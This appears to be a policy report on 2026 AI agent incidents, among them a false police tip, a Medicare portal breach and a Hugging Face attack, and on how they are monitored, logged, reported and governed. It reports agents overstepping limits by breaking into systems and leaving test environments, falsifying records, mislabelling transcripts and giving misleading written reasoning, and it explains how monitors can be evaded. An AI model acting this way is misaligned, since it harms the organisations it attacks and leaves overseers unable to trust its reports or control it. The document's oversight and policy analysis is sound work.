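| US visa forms | May and August | Late September, more than 110 days after the May forms | By 9 October |

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* quotes the police statement that gives the Philadelphia dates. Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved killing, it wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample text, not trying to deceive anyone.

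One likely reason for the delay is that the tip broke no rule that a simple monitor could check. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions prohibited logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not sending forms. The police website's spam filter then caught the tip, so no detective saw it and complained. Police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

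In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending, and the agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The government's documents, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order, show several delays. OpenAI recorded the incident by 12 August, while searching billions of old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. It then waited another four weeks before telling anyone in Australia.

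According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says the second delay occurred because it wanted to finish investigating and send a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared early findings sooner. It eventually emailed a public address for security tips, which the agency checked once a day. Staff saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

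Press reports usually give the delay as 84 days. That figure runs from 18 June, the date in America when the agent broke in, to 10 September, the date in Australia when the email arrived. Using Australian dates for both events, the delay was 83 days.

The record of the visa forms is the least exact. A State Department spokesman said the applications were incomplete and nobody processed them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Anthropic discovered its incidents involving government systems in late September, according to a White House statement quoted in Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. The model was still filing forms in August, so a monitor that had caught the May applications could have prevented the later ones.

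None of the three incidents did much damage, but in each case the affected organisation failed to recognise what had happened and learned of it from the developer. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach. Developers therefore can't assume that a victim will notice what their own monitors miss, particularly when the agent's actions look like routine use or spam.

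### Keeping records long enough

Delays this long are also a problem for investigators, because many organisations delete their logs after about 90 days. A 90-day log of the Philadelphia tip would have lasted until 16 October, nine days after the police heard about it. A 90-day log of the Medicare breach would have lasted until 17 September. Services Australia, which runs the portal, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, five days after the log would have been deleted. Any 90-day log of the May visa forms would have been deleted before Anthropic found the forms.

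Other incidents took even longer to discover. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside company's system in January 2026, and SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic found the evidence in August. By then, the victim's ordinary logs would have been gone for months, leaving Anthropic's transcript as the main record of what the agent did.

A log should last at least as long as it takes to detect an incident, tell the affected party and investigate. Based on the evidence from 2026, a year would be more sensible than 90 days. Storing every transcript for that long is expensive, and it also creates a privacy risk when customers are involved. It would be cheaper to keep full transcripts only for high-risk tests and, for everything else, a short record of which agent connected to which system, when, and with which credential.

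### When written reasoning stops being reliable

Written reasoning has been unusually helpful because many agents openly describe what they are doing, even when it is wrong. This reasoning is also the record most likely to get worse. In September 2026, OpenAI said its Astra model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

Such a decline is easy to miss. If the monitor in the earlier example caught only 45% of bad sessions instead of 90%, staff would receive about 1,005 alerts a day instead of 1,009. Their work would feel the same, even though the company would be missing more than half of the bad sessions.

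A model's written reasoning can also be readable and still mislead. Anthropic's assessment of its cyber incidents describes how Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software is installed. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic found clear evidence in the environment that it was not, and that the model's actions were consistent with knowing this. The model may have talked itself into a convenient belief, or the written belief may have had little to do with its behaviour. In either case, a monitor that accepted the explanation would have cleared the model's actions.

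Auditors can compare what a model writes with what it does, and replay an episode with clearer evidence to see whether the behaviour changes. They can also use *interpretability* research, which tries to identify what a model's internal calculations represent. TechRadar reports that Anthropic researchers used it on Mythos Preview before release and found signals linked to concealment and strategic manipulation that did not always show up in the model's answers. These methods are still a supplement to checking a model's actions, because a signal that researchers have labelled "concealment" might also appear when a model is merely reading about somebody who hides something.

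Developers can make a model's reasoning less reliable as evidence of cheating if they penalise the model for what a monitor finds there. Suppose a model cheats in 100 training runs and its reasoning reveals the cheating in 80 of them. If the developer penalises the 80 runs that the monitor flags, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer cheating or by no longer revealing it. Training rewards both changes equally, so the monitor might flag nothing while the cheating continues.

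The usual advice is not to train a model against its monitor. This rules out the most direct way to correct a fault the monitor finds, but the developer can still use the alert to fix the training task that rewarded cheating. *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), a Russian news report, says that Anthropic is revising its training tasks so that models do not gain by getting around restrictions. Even then, a team that keeps adjusting its training until the alerts stop is also selecting for models that the monitor can't catch. It would be safer to keep at least one monitor whose results play no part in training decisions.

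### Records an agent cannot change

An agent that can edit a log can defeat every monitor that relies on that log. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records in July, and in simulations that Anthropic (2026) ran on models from six developers, agents sometimes altered records or mislabelled transcripts. The researchers were looking for such failures, so the simulations don't show how common they are in normal use. Mislabelling is especially concerning for companies that use one AI model to review another, because a human reviewer may see only the label.

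The best protection is to have something other than the agent write the record. A network device can log each connection from outside the agent's machine, and the receiving system can log what arrived. If the agent's transcript lists three connections and the network log lists four, staff know that the transcript is missing one. The TechRadar article recommends treating an agent's account of itself as a claim to test against such records.

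A log can also be designed to reveal later changes. Each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so anyone who alters an old entry has to recalculate the code in every entry that follows. If a separate machine regularly stores the latest code, the recalculated code will not match the stored one. This method does not detect entries that were false from the start, so a company still needs a second source to check entries against.

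### Testing the monitors

A company can measure how much its monitors miss by inserting staged misconduct into the normal flow of sessions without telling the reviewers, then counting how many cases reach them and how long each takes. If 90 of 100 staged cases reach the reviewers, the true detection rate for events of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. With only 10 staged cases, detecting 9 would be consistent with a rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

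A planted event can also test the steps that follow an alert. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring tool worked, but the responders let the test continue. That response would have passed a drill that ends when the alert appears, so drills should run until somebody stops the agent.

Planted events test only for problems that their designers thought of. Anthropic tested its new detectors on the incidents it disclosed in October, including the police tip, and according to the Russian report the detectors blocked every one. That test is worth doing, but the company already knew what those incidents looked like, so the result is much weaker evidence that the detectors would catch a new kind of misconduct.

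Outside testers can help because they try things the designers did not think of. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent weeks trying to get past Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. This supports the case for monitoring in one respect, because developers can repair weaknesses that a friendly tester finds first. But one person working for a few weeks can show only that certain weaknesses exist. A capable agent that wanted to avoid notice would have far more attempts than the tester did, because a company runs millions of agent sessions.

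Outside scrutiny can also reveal records that nobody has checked. Anthropic's first review missed the January break-in because it left out a separate batch of transcripts, which the company found while gathering material for METR. Anthropic later scanned 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A monitor can't flag a session it never receives, so besides a good detector, a company needs a complete list of where its agents are running and someone to compare that list with what the monitors cover.

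## Getting incidents and near misses reported and investigated

A developer that finds an incident in its own records can fix the fault without telling anyone. Other developers may then make the same mistake, and officials can't respond to a danger they haven't heard about. After news broke in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, the company said the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behaviour, PYMNTS reports. A few laws require reports, but the American laws covered few, if any, of that year's incidents.

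### Seven design choices

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) divide the design of a reporting system into seven choices. They reviewed nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

| Choice | Options | Example from other industries |
|---|---|---|
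| Goal | Learning, or holding someone accountable | Few systems do both |
| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, staff, companies or outsiders; a regulator or another body | Farm workers, doctors, poison centres and most state governments share data on pesticide harm |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Most safety systems take no reports of rights violations |
| How far the risk has gone | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss or harm | In one hospital study, 82% of reported incidents did no harm |
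| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Manufacturers file about 90% of the reports in a US medical-device database because the law requires it |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Companies under a legal duty usually report openly or confidentially |
| What follows a report | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | 22 US agencies have at least 45 sometimes duplicate rules on reporting cyber incidents, so the data are hard to combine |

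The goal of a reporting system limits most of the other choices in its design. People who expect a fine for admitting a mistake will probably keep quiet, so a system for learning has to protect them, while a system for accountability needs penalties. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need several systems, each with one goal.

Legal duties to report serious harm can work. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. But companies exploit gaps in these laws. Where states exempted encrypted data, companies did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this gap received 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches.

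A narrow legal definition also excludes most of the events people could learn from. Wei and Heim cite one estimate that near misses in healthcare are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Industries usually collect near-miss reports through voluntary systems.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew that had not heard the warning made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

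The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1975, lets pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff report incidents and near misses. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation, has NASA run the system. NASA has no power to punish anyone who reports, and it removes names and other identifying details before adding a report to the database.

With some exceptions, the FAA can't use the reports to enforce its rules. Under its published policy, the FAA also waives the fine or suspension for a violation if the person reported it to NASA within 10 days, did not act deliberately and has had no other violation in five years. It may still record the violation. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

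According to Wei and Heim, the system had received more than 2 million reports by 2023, an average of over 40,000 a year. It regularly produces warnings about hazards and has revealed information that no other source had. They attribute its success to the protection it offers and to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design.

The model does not always work in other industries. NASA also runs a similar system for railways, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Having a neutral body receive reports is therefore not enough to make companies join.

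Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would join readily either. Developers compete fiercely and guard technical details that others would need in order to learn from an incident. Trade unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but AI companies have almost none. Close cooperation could also lead officials to serve the industry they are meant to supervise.

Getting incidents reported should in one respect be easier in AI than in rail, because persuading five or six frontier developers to report would cover most of the relevant incidents. But with so few companies, removing names from reports does little to hide a company's identity. Anyone who read about hundreds of agents attacking a site that hosts AI models would know which company was responsible.

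Pilots can also report without their employer's permission, whereas AI laws put the duty to report on companies. Under a similar system for AI, an OpenAI engineer who disagreed with the decision to continue the test on 27 June could have told a neutral body that day.

### The rules in California, New York and the EU

Several governments have passed laws that require AI developers to report some incidents. Wei and Heim list China and South Korea among them, and Illinois has a law similar to California's, according to The Paypers. The table compares the rules in *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary and sets out how a company can meet the AI Act's requirements.

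| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duty since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Reportable incident | Tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) that causes death or injury; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; loss of control that causes death or injury; or a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring and materially increases catastrophic risk | The same four events | An incident that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment |
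| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm or a rights breach |
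| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour notices, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for 24-hour notices, a suitable authority such as the police | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
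| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only harm that results from a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must report, but the states can fine only those with annual revenue above $500 million.

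In the EU, a company that follows the Code also sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, fall under a different article of the AI Act, for which the European Commission (2025) drafted separate guidance.

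The state deadlines start only when a developer discovers an incident or has enough facts to recognise it, so they don't penalise slow detection. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after finding it. If these laws had covered the tip, Anthropic would have met California's 15-day deadline but missed New York's 72-hour one. OpenAI finished investigating the Medicare breach before telling Australia about it, but a developer covered by New York's law may have to report before its investigation is complete. According to National Law Review, the 72 hours can start before final confirmation, and the developer can correct its report later.

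### Three incidents tested against the definitions

The table applies each definition to the Hugging Face attack, the false police tip and the US visa forms. The last column uses the voluntary federal definition of a control incident.

| Incident | California | New York, had its law been in force | EU | Federal definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | No, according to state officials, though this is arguable | Same as California | Yes under the Code; disputed under the Act | Yes |
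| Police tip | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Visa forms | No | No | No | Yes |

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office added that the law was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The attack clearly falls outside three of the four categories, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion.

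The category for deceptive models is less clear. California's law excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI's test was designed to make models hack, so it falls outside that exclusion, although KQED reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of safety evaluation. Some of the agents falsified records during the test, but they were trying to fool an automated scorer, which may not count as one of OpenAI's "controls or monitoring". The deception would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The officials' conclusion is reasonable, but Snow gave it about two weeks before the outside investigators published their findings about falsified records.

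In Europe, the attack fits the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which has a five-day reporting deadline. It is less clear whether the Act itself required a report. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points out that the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market, and that the reporting duty relates to market access. This argument might apply to the unreleased model behind most of the attack, but not to GPT-5.6 Sol if it was already on the market.

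Officials quoted in The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their incidents before the public heard of them. For OpenAI, that means within about a day of connecting its agents to the attack. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI also reported that incident, but a Commission spokesperson would not say when. The incident happened in the spring, and without a filing date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported it promptly.

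Neither the police tip nor the visa applications did enough damage to fall under any of the three laws. The tip was deceptive, but it could have misled the police, not the developer. It also came from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, which may not meet the states' computing threshold. Under the federal guidance, an event is a control incident only if an agent compromises its operator's limits. The model that filed the visa applications met this condition by leaving its practice environment. The tip is a doubtful case because the model's instructions did not forbid sending forms.

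These gaps are partly deliberate. California's lawmakers narrowed the duty to report hacking to cases involving physical harm, while New York's bill at the time also covered potential harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*. New York's governor later obtained amendments that brought the state's law closer to California's, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes. New York's shorter deadline therefore makes little difference to incidents like those of 2026, because developers would not have to report them.

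### The planned federal process

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump set up in October 2026, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, it assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to design a reporting process. Hoefer wrote in early November that the government was still building that process. Meanwhile, NIST and two security agencies have opened channels for developers to voluntarily report control incidents and near misses.

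Michael's department does not regulate AI companies, so they could be more willing to talk to it, just as pilots are more willing to talk to NASA because it does not regulate them. But the department is a military body with reasons to keep reports secret, so other developers and the public might learn little from them.

The federal process could replace the state rules. Both states may accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are equivalent or stricter. New York would still get a copy of each report, but California's law allows its office to accept a federal system that sends nothing to the state. California should ask for copies before it accepts such a system.

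### Near misses without too many reports

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations:

- require reports of near misses;
- cover training, testing and internal use;
- require independent investigations of serious cases;
- make it easier to tell whose agent did something;
- specify which data developers must keep;
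- try out legal protection for early, candid reports;
- make developers plan and carry out repairs, and share the lessons.

Covering near misses would close the main gap in the American laws. California's reporting form already includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use, so incidents inside a company are covered if they do enough harm. In the EU, the exemption for testing before release may matter more, so the recommendation on training and testing may be more useful there.

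A government can afford enough staff to read reports of near misses, even if there are thousands a year. Suppose AI models cause 20 harmful incidents a year and near misses are 300 times as common. Officials would then receive 6,000 reports of near misses a year. At two hours each, reading them would take 12,000 hours, or about seven full-time staff.

A loose definition of an incident would produce far more reports. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview got around restrictions in less than 0.01% of responses. At a rate just under that limit, a company whose models give a million responses a day would have almost 100 cases a day, or about 36,000 a year. That is nearly as many reports as NASA receives from all of American aviation in an average year.

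Developers could instead file individual reports only for serious near misses, such as isolated agents cooperating to cross a limit (Level 3 on the scale proposed earlier), and send quarterly totals for everything else. California already requires large developers to send quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and could collect the totals at the same time.

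Under such a rule, the behaviour that OpenAI staff saw around 26 May would have required a report by about 10 June, a month before the break-in. The report would have helped only if an official had read it and asked what OpenAI was doing about the behaviour. A serious report can sit unread if nobody sorts incoming reports quickly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) treats how California sorts them as a design choice that will affect the state's management of AI risks for years.

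The definition also has to be specific. Wei and Heim describe how, when the rules were unclear, American carmakers avoided handing over documents about safety defects by denying that the defects existed or affected safety. One manufacturer later recalled cars for the fault it had denied. An AI company could similarly call an escape a configuration error. That would be harder if the definition were "an agent contacted a system that was not on the test's list of permitted destinations".

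### Whether to protect companies that report

A safe harbour protects people or companies from some legal consequences if they report a problem. A candid report explains what failed and when the company knew. That would help a developer prevent the next incident, but it could also help someone sue the company. In a survey of doctors that Wei and Heim cite, 72% said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not demand the reports in court cases.

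A simple calculation shows why a company might stay silent. Let R be the cost of an incident becoming known, such as lawsuits and lost customers, F the fine for failing to report it, and q the chance that it comes out anyway. Reporting costs R. Silence costs q × (R + F) on average, so a company that looks only at money reports when

R < q × (R + F)

Suppose R is $20 million and q is 20%. With California's maximum fine of $1 million, silence costs the company an average of $4.2 million, almost $16 million less than reporting. New York's $3 million fine for repeat violations raises the average cost of silence only to $4.6 million. For a company with $40 billion in turnover, the maximum EU fine is $1.2 billion, and silence would cost an average of $244 million.

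The fine would have to exceed $80 million to make reporting cheaper. Alternatively, a safe harbour could bring the cost of reporting below $4.2 million, as long as companies that stay silent don't get the same protection. In practice, companies also care about trust and employees who might leak. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack even though California did not require it to.

The objection to a safe harbour is that it may shield negligence. Suppose OpenAI had reported the alert of 27 June, received protection, let the test continue and then attacked Hugging Face two weeks later. Protecting the company for the whole course of events would reward it for reporting the alert and then ignoring the danger.

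Aviation's conditions avoid much of this problem. Protection for AI companies could likewise require a report within days and exclude deliberate violations. It could also end if the company continues the activity without fixing the cause, and still let victims sue for harm. The report itself could not be used in court, but the underlying logs could. Under these conditions, OpenAI would have had protection for its June report but not for the attack in July.

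The EU offers weaker protection to those who report. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that it is unclear whether this will hold in practice. GovAI recommends trying out protection for those who report, which is sensible because nobody knows how AI companies would respond to it.

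Any safe harbour needs to come with a duty to keep evidence. Wei and Heim warn that companies fearing lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records, leaving little to report or investigate. California requires a developer to keep unredacted versions of the safety documents it publishes for five years, but does not require it to keep agents' transcripts or network logs. The federal guidance asks developers to preserve evidence and keep tamper-resistant logs, but it is voluntary.

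### Tracing agents and sharing lessons

Better attribution would help victims report incidents themselves. The Philadelphia police and the State Department received forms with no sign that an AI model had sent them. If Anthropic's network had attached the company's name and a run number to everything its test agents sent out, either recipient could have asked the company about the form that week. The label should come from the network because an agent could remove a label it attached itself. A network label works only for traffic that the developer controls, however. OpenAI's agents used strangers' credentials and public services, so a label might have disappeared before Hugging Face saw anything.

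Secrecy is a harder problem because it encourages reporting but keeps others from learning from the reports. In New York, the first official summary of incidents is due in 2028. If a developer reports an incident in January 2027, its rivals could wait a year for an anonymised account, and might train several new models in the meantime. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other companies have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute says it is unclear how they use the agreement.

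Officials could publish short warnings within days that describe what agents did but leave out how to repeat it. Another developer could have acted on the warning "Agents used a shared software service to exchange messages; check whether yours can", which would not have revealed the service's flaw to criminals. As Wei and Heim note, sharing details of security weaknesses carries risks, while information about safety hazards must spread for others to learn from it. Readers might still guess which company was involved, so developers would have to accept some embarrassment in exchange for learning from others.

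Follow-up is the least controversial of GovAI's recommendations, and it might have mattered most in July, when OpenAI repaired its software service and restarted its tests within two days. If an official had asked whether the repair would stop agents from looking for another way out, OpenAI would have had to consider why the agents were trying to get out.

### What a full investigation needs

A company's report on its own incident rarely shows why the incident happened. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations to establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether the agents deceived people or cooperated with one another. Investigators would also test whether the agents would have gone further in different circumstances. They would then look for the causes in training and check whether the developer's planned fixes address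 them.

METR's proposal includes four kinds of access for investigators. They need to run the models themselves to test whether an agent would repeat its behaviour after a small change, which a transcript can't show. They need complete transcripts or the original test environments to reconstruct events. They need to interview staff to learn things transcripts don't record, such as why an engineer let a test continue. And they need to search the training data to see how often the behaviour had already occurred in training.

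For a more thorough study, investigators could remove part of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. If it does, that is close to proof that the removed data caused it. But retraining a frontier model is very expensive, so they might have to use a smaller one and hope that it behaves similarly. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but with a narrower one, investigators could publish basic facts sooner.

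OpenAI's terms gave the outside team that studied the Hugging Face attack only part of this access. GovAI wants the law to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, so that companies do not decide whether they are investigated.

The usual model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American plane crashes. It has no regulatory power, and Wei and Heim write that it is insulated from politics. Outside experts and the parties to an accident can take part in its investigations, and they cooperate partly to get access to information. Plaintiffs can't use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, though they can use the facts its investigators collect. Its independence matters when a regulator is partly to blame, because regulators may avoid collecting information that makes them look bad.

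An AI equivalent would need staff who can read training code, and computers to run models that are too sensitive to leave the developer's premises. It would also need some legal power to demand access, because companies with more to hide would be less likely to grant it voluntarily. Audits can't replace such investigations. Illinois will require independent audits from 2027, according to The Paypers, but these check whether a developer complies with safety rules, not why an agent attacked someone.

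### When a company does not report

All these rules depend on the company to recognise a reportable incident and admit to it. At the August hearing, California assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to Mission Local. Members of the public can also report incidents to the states, but unlike employees, they rarely see what happens inside a developer.

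SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing or silencing "covered employees" who report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law's transparency and reporting rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and show the complaints to directors every quarter.

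The law makes retaliation fairly hard to defend in court. If an employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

One large gap in SB 53's whistleblower protection is that it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would qualify, but an engineer who maintains a software service and finds messages from AI agents on it might not. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53.

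The other gap comes from the high threshold for reportable incidents. Since officials decided that the Hugging Face attack was not reportable, OpenAI would not have broken any reporting rule by hiding it. To be protected, an employee who exposed it would have had to argue that it revealed a substantial danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That argument might succeed, but a cautious employee would not want to rely on it. New York's law has no whistleblower protections of its own. Both states could largely solve this problem by protecting any worker who reports a control incident or serious near miss in good faith, whether or not the company had to report it.

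## Writing if-then commitments that are kept

When someone reports a danger sign, somebody else still has to decide what to do, and that person may be about to launch a product. A company can make part of that decision in advance through an if-then commitment. AI developers have published many such commitments since 2023. In 2026 their models began to meet some of the conditions, so it is now possible to check whether the developers kept their commitments.

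### Karnofsky's framework

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) sets out the idea, which he had worked on with METR in 2023. A developer promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay release or development if they are not. People can support this without agreeing about when dangerous AI will arrive. Someone who expects it next year should expect the promise to take effect soon, while someone who doubts it will ever arrive gives up little beyond the cost of testing.

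Karnofsky's main example is a model that can guide a person through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He suggests that the commitment apply if the model gives someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, a better than 10% chance of success. The developer may release such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get this advice, and store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't meet both conditions may not release the model or even keep it.

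The condition is hard to test. The ideal experiment, which nobody should run, would have novices try to build a weapon with and without the model's help. Testers can substitute laboratory work on a harmless pathogen, but they mostly use questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails these questions probably can't advise a terrorist, but passing them doesn't establish that it can, so Karnofsky recommends leaving a buffer and acting when tests suggest the capability is near.

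By the time Karnofsky wrote about if-then commitments, Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023) and Google DeepMind (2024) had published policies that contained them. Sixteen companies had also signed the Seoul commitments of 2024, agreeing to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below the threshold. Karnofsky described all this as prototyping. He did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he wanted regulation to follow once the methods had matured.

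### Triggers for what a model can do and what it has done

A capability trigger depends on what a model can do when testers ask, such as break into a well-defended network, while a misbehaviour trigger depends on what it has done unasked, such as alter a log. Karnofsky wrote about capability triggers, and he thought that for risks that build up through many small incidents, noticing and reacting might work better than making commitments in advance. The misconduct of 2026 built up this way, but the staff who noticed it at OpenAI in May and June did not react, so a written trigger would have been useful there too.

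A company needs both capability triggers and misbehaviour triggers. A capability trigger can take effect before a model does anything wrong, but a model that hides its ability in tests can avoid it. A misbehaviour trigger works even if people disagree about how capable the model is, but only after somebody catches the model misbehaving.

The published policies of Anthropic and OpenAI rely mainly on capability. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective 8 July) with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

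| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons; ability to sabotage from a position of trust; ability to automate AI research | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement |
| Main promise | Publish risk reports and carry out planned safeguards; delay only in certain competitive situations | High: adequate safeguards before release. Critical: halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
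| If a model deceives or evades its overseers | Describe its tendencies and the company's monitoring in a risk report | If the model is at High or Critical, show that the safeguards would still work |
| If rivals are less careful | No general promise to delay | May relax safeguards, but must say so publicly and stay more protective than the rival |
| Who decides | Chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer"; the board and an oversight trust must also approve if the case relies heavily on what rivals are doing | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee oversees them |

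Neither company promises in these documents to withdraw a model that it catches deceiving its overseers. Anthropic would find its next risk report harder to write, because it thinks developers should be able to argue strongly that their models will not commit serious sabotage. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in situations its written commitments don't cover. OpenAI's staff would have to revise their argument that the safeguards are sufficient. These requirements are sensible, but a company could meet both while keeping the model running.

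Google DeepMind's 2024 framework also used capability triggers and let the company choose safeguards case by case. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Google promised to put further work on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests, so it could choose more testing instead of a pause. Google revised the framework in 2025 to cover models whose reasoning might help them get around oversight, but this trigger is also based on capability.

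The nearest thing to a misbehaviour trigger is OpenAI's new rule that staff should pause an activity unless they can dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring behind this rule covers all training by trial and error and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The rule has an observable trigger, a deadline and a default action, but as announced it stops only the activity that raised the alert. OpenAI did not say what a confirmed alert would mean for the model's release.

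### How Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause

Under its original policy, Anthropic said it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

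The early policy did change what Anthropic built. Anthropic (2026), explaining why it later rewrote the policy, says it developed better filters against weapons questions to comply, and turned on its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards for some models in May 2025. It turned them on even where it was unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold. If-then commitments are supposed to work this way, although Anthropic could meet this one at a reasonable cost.

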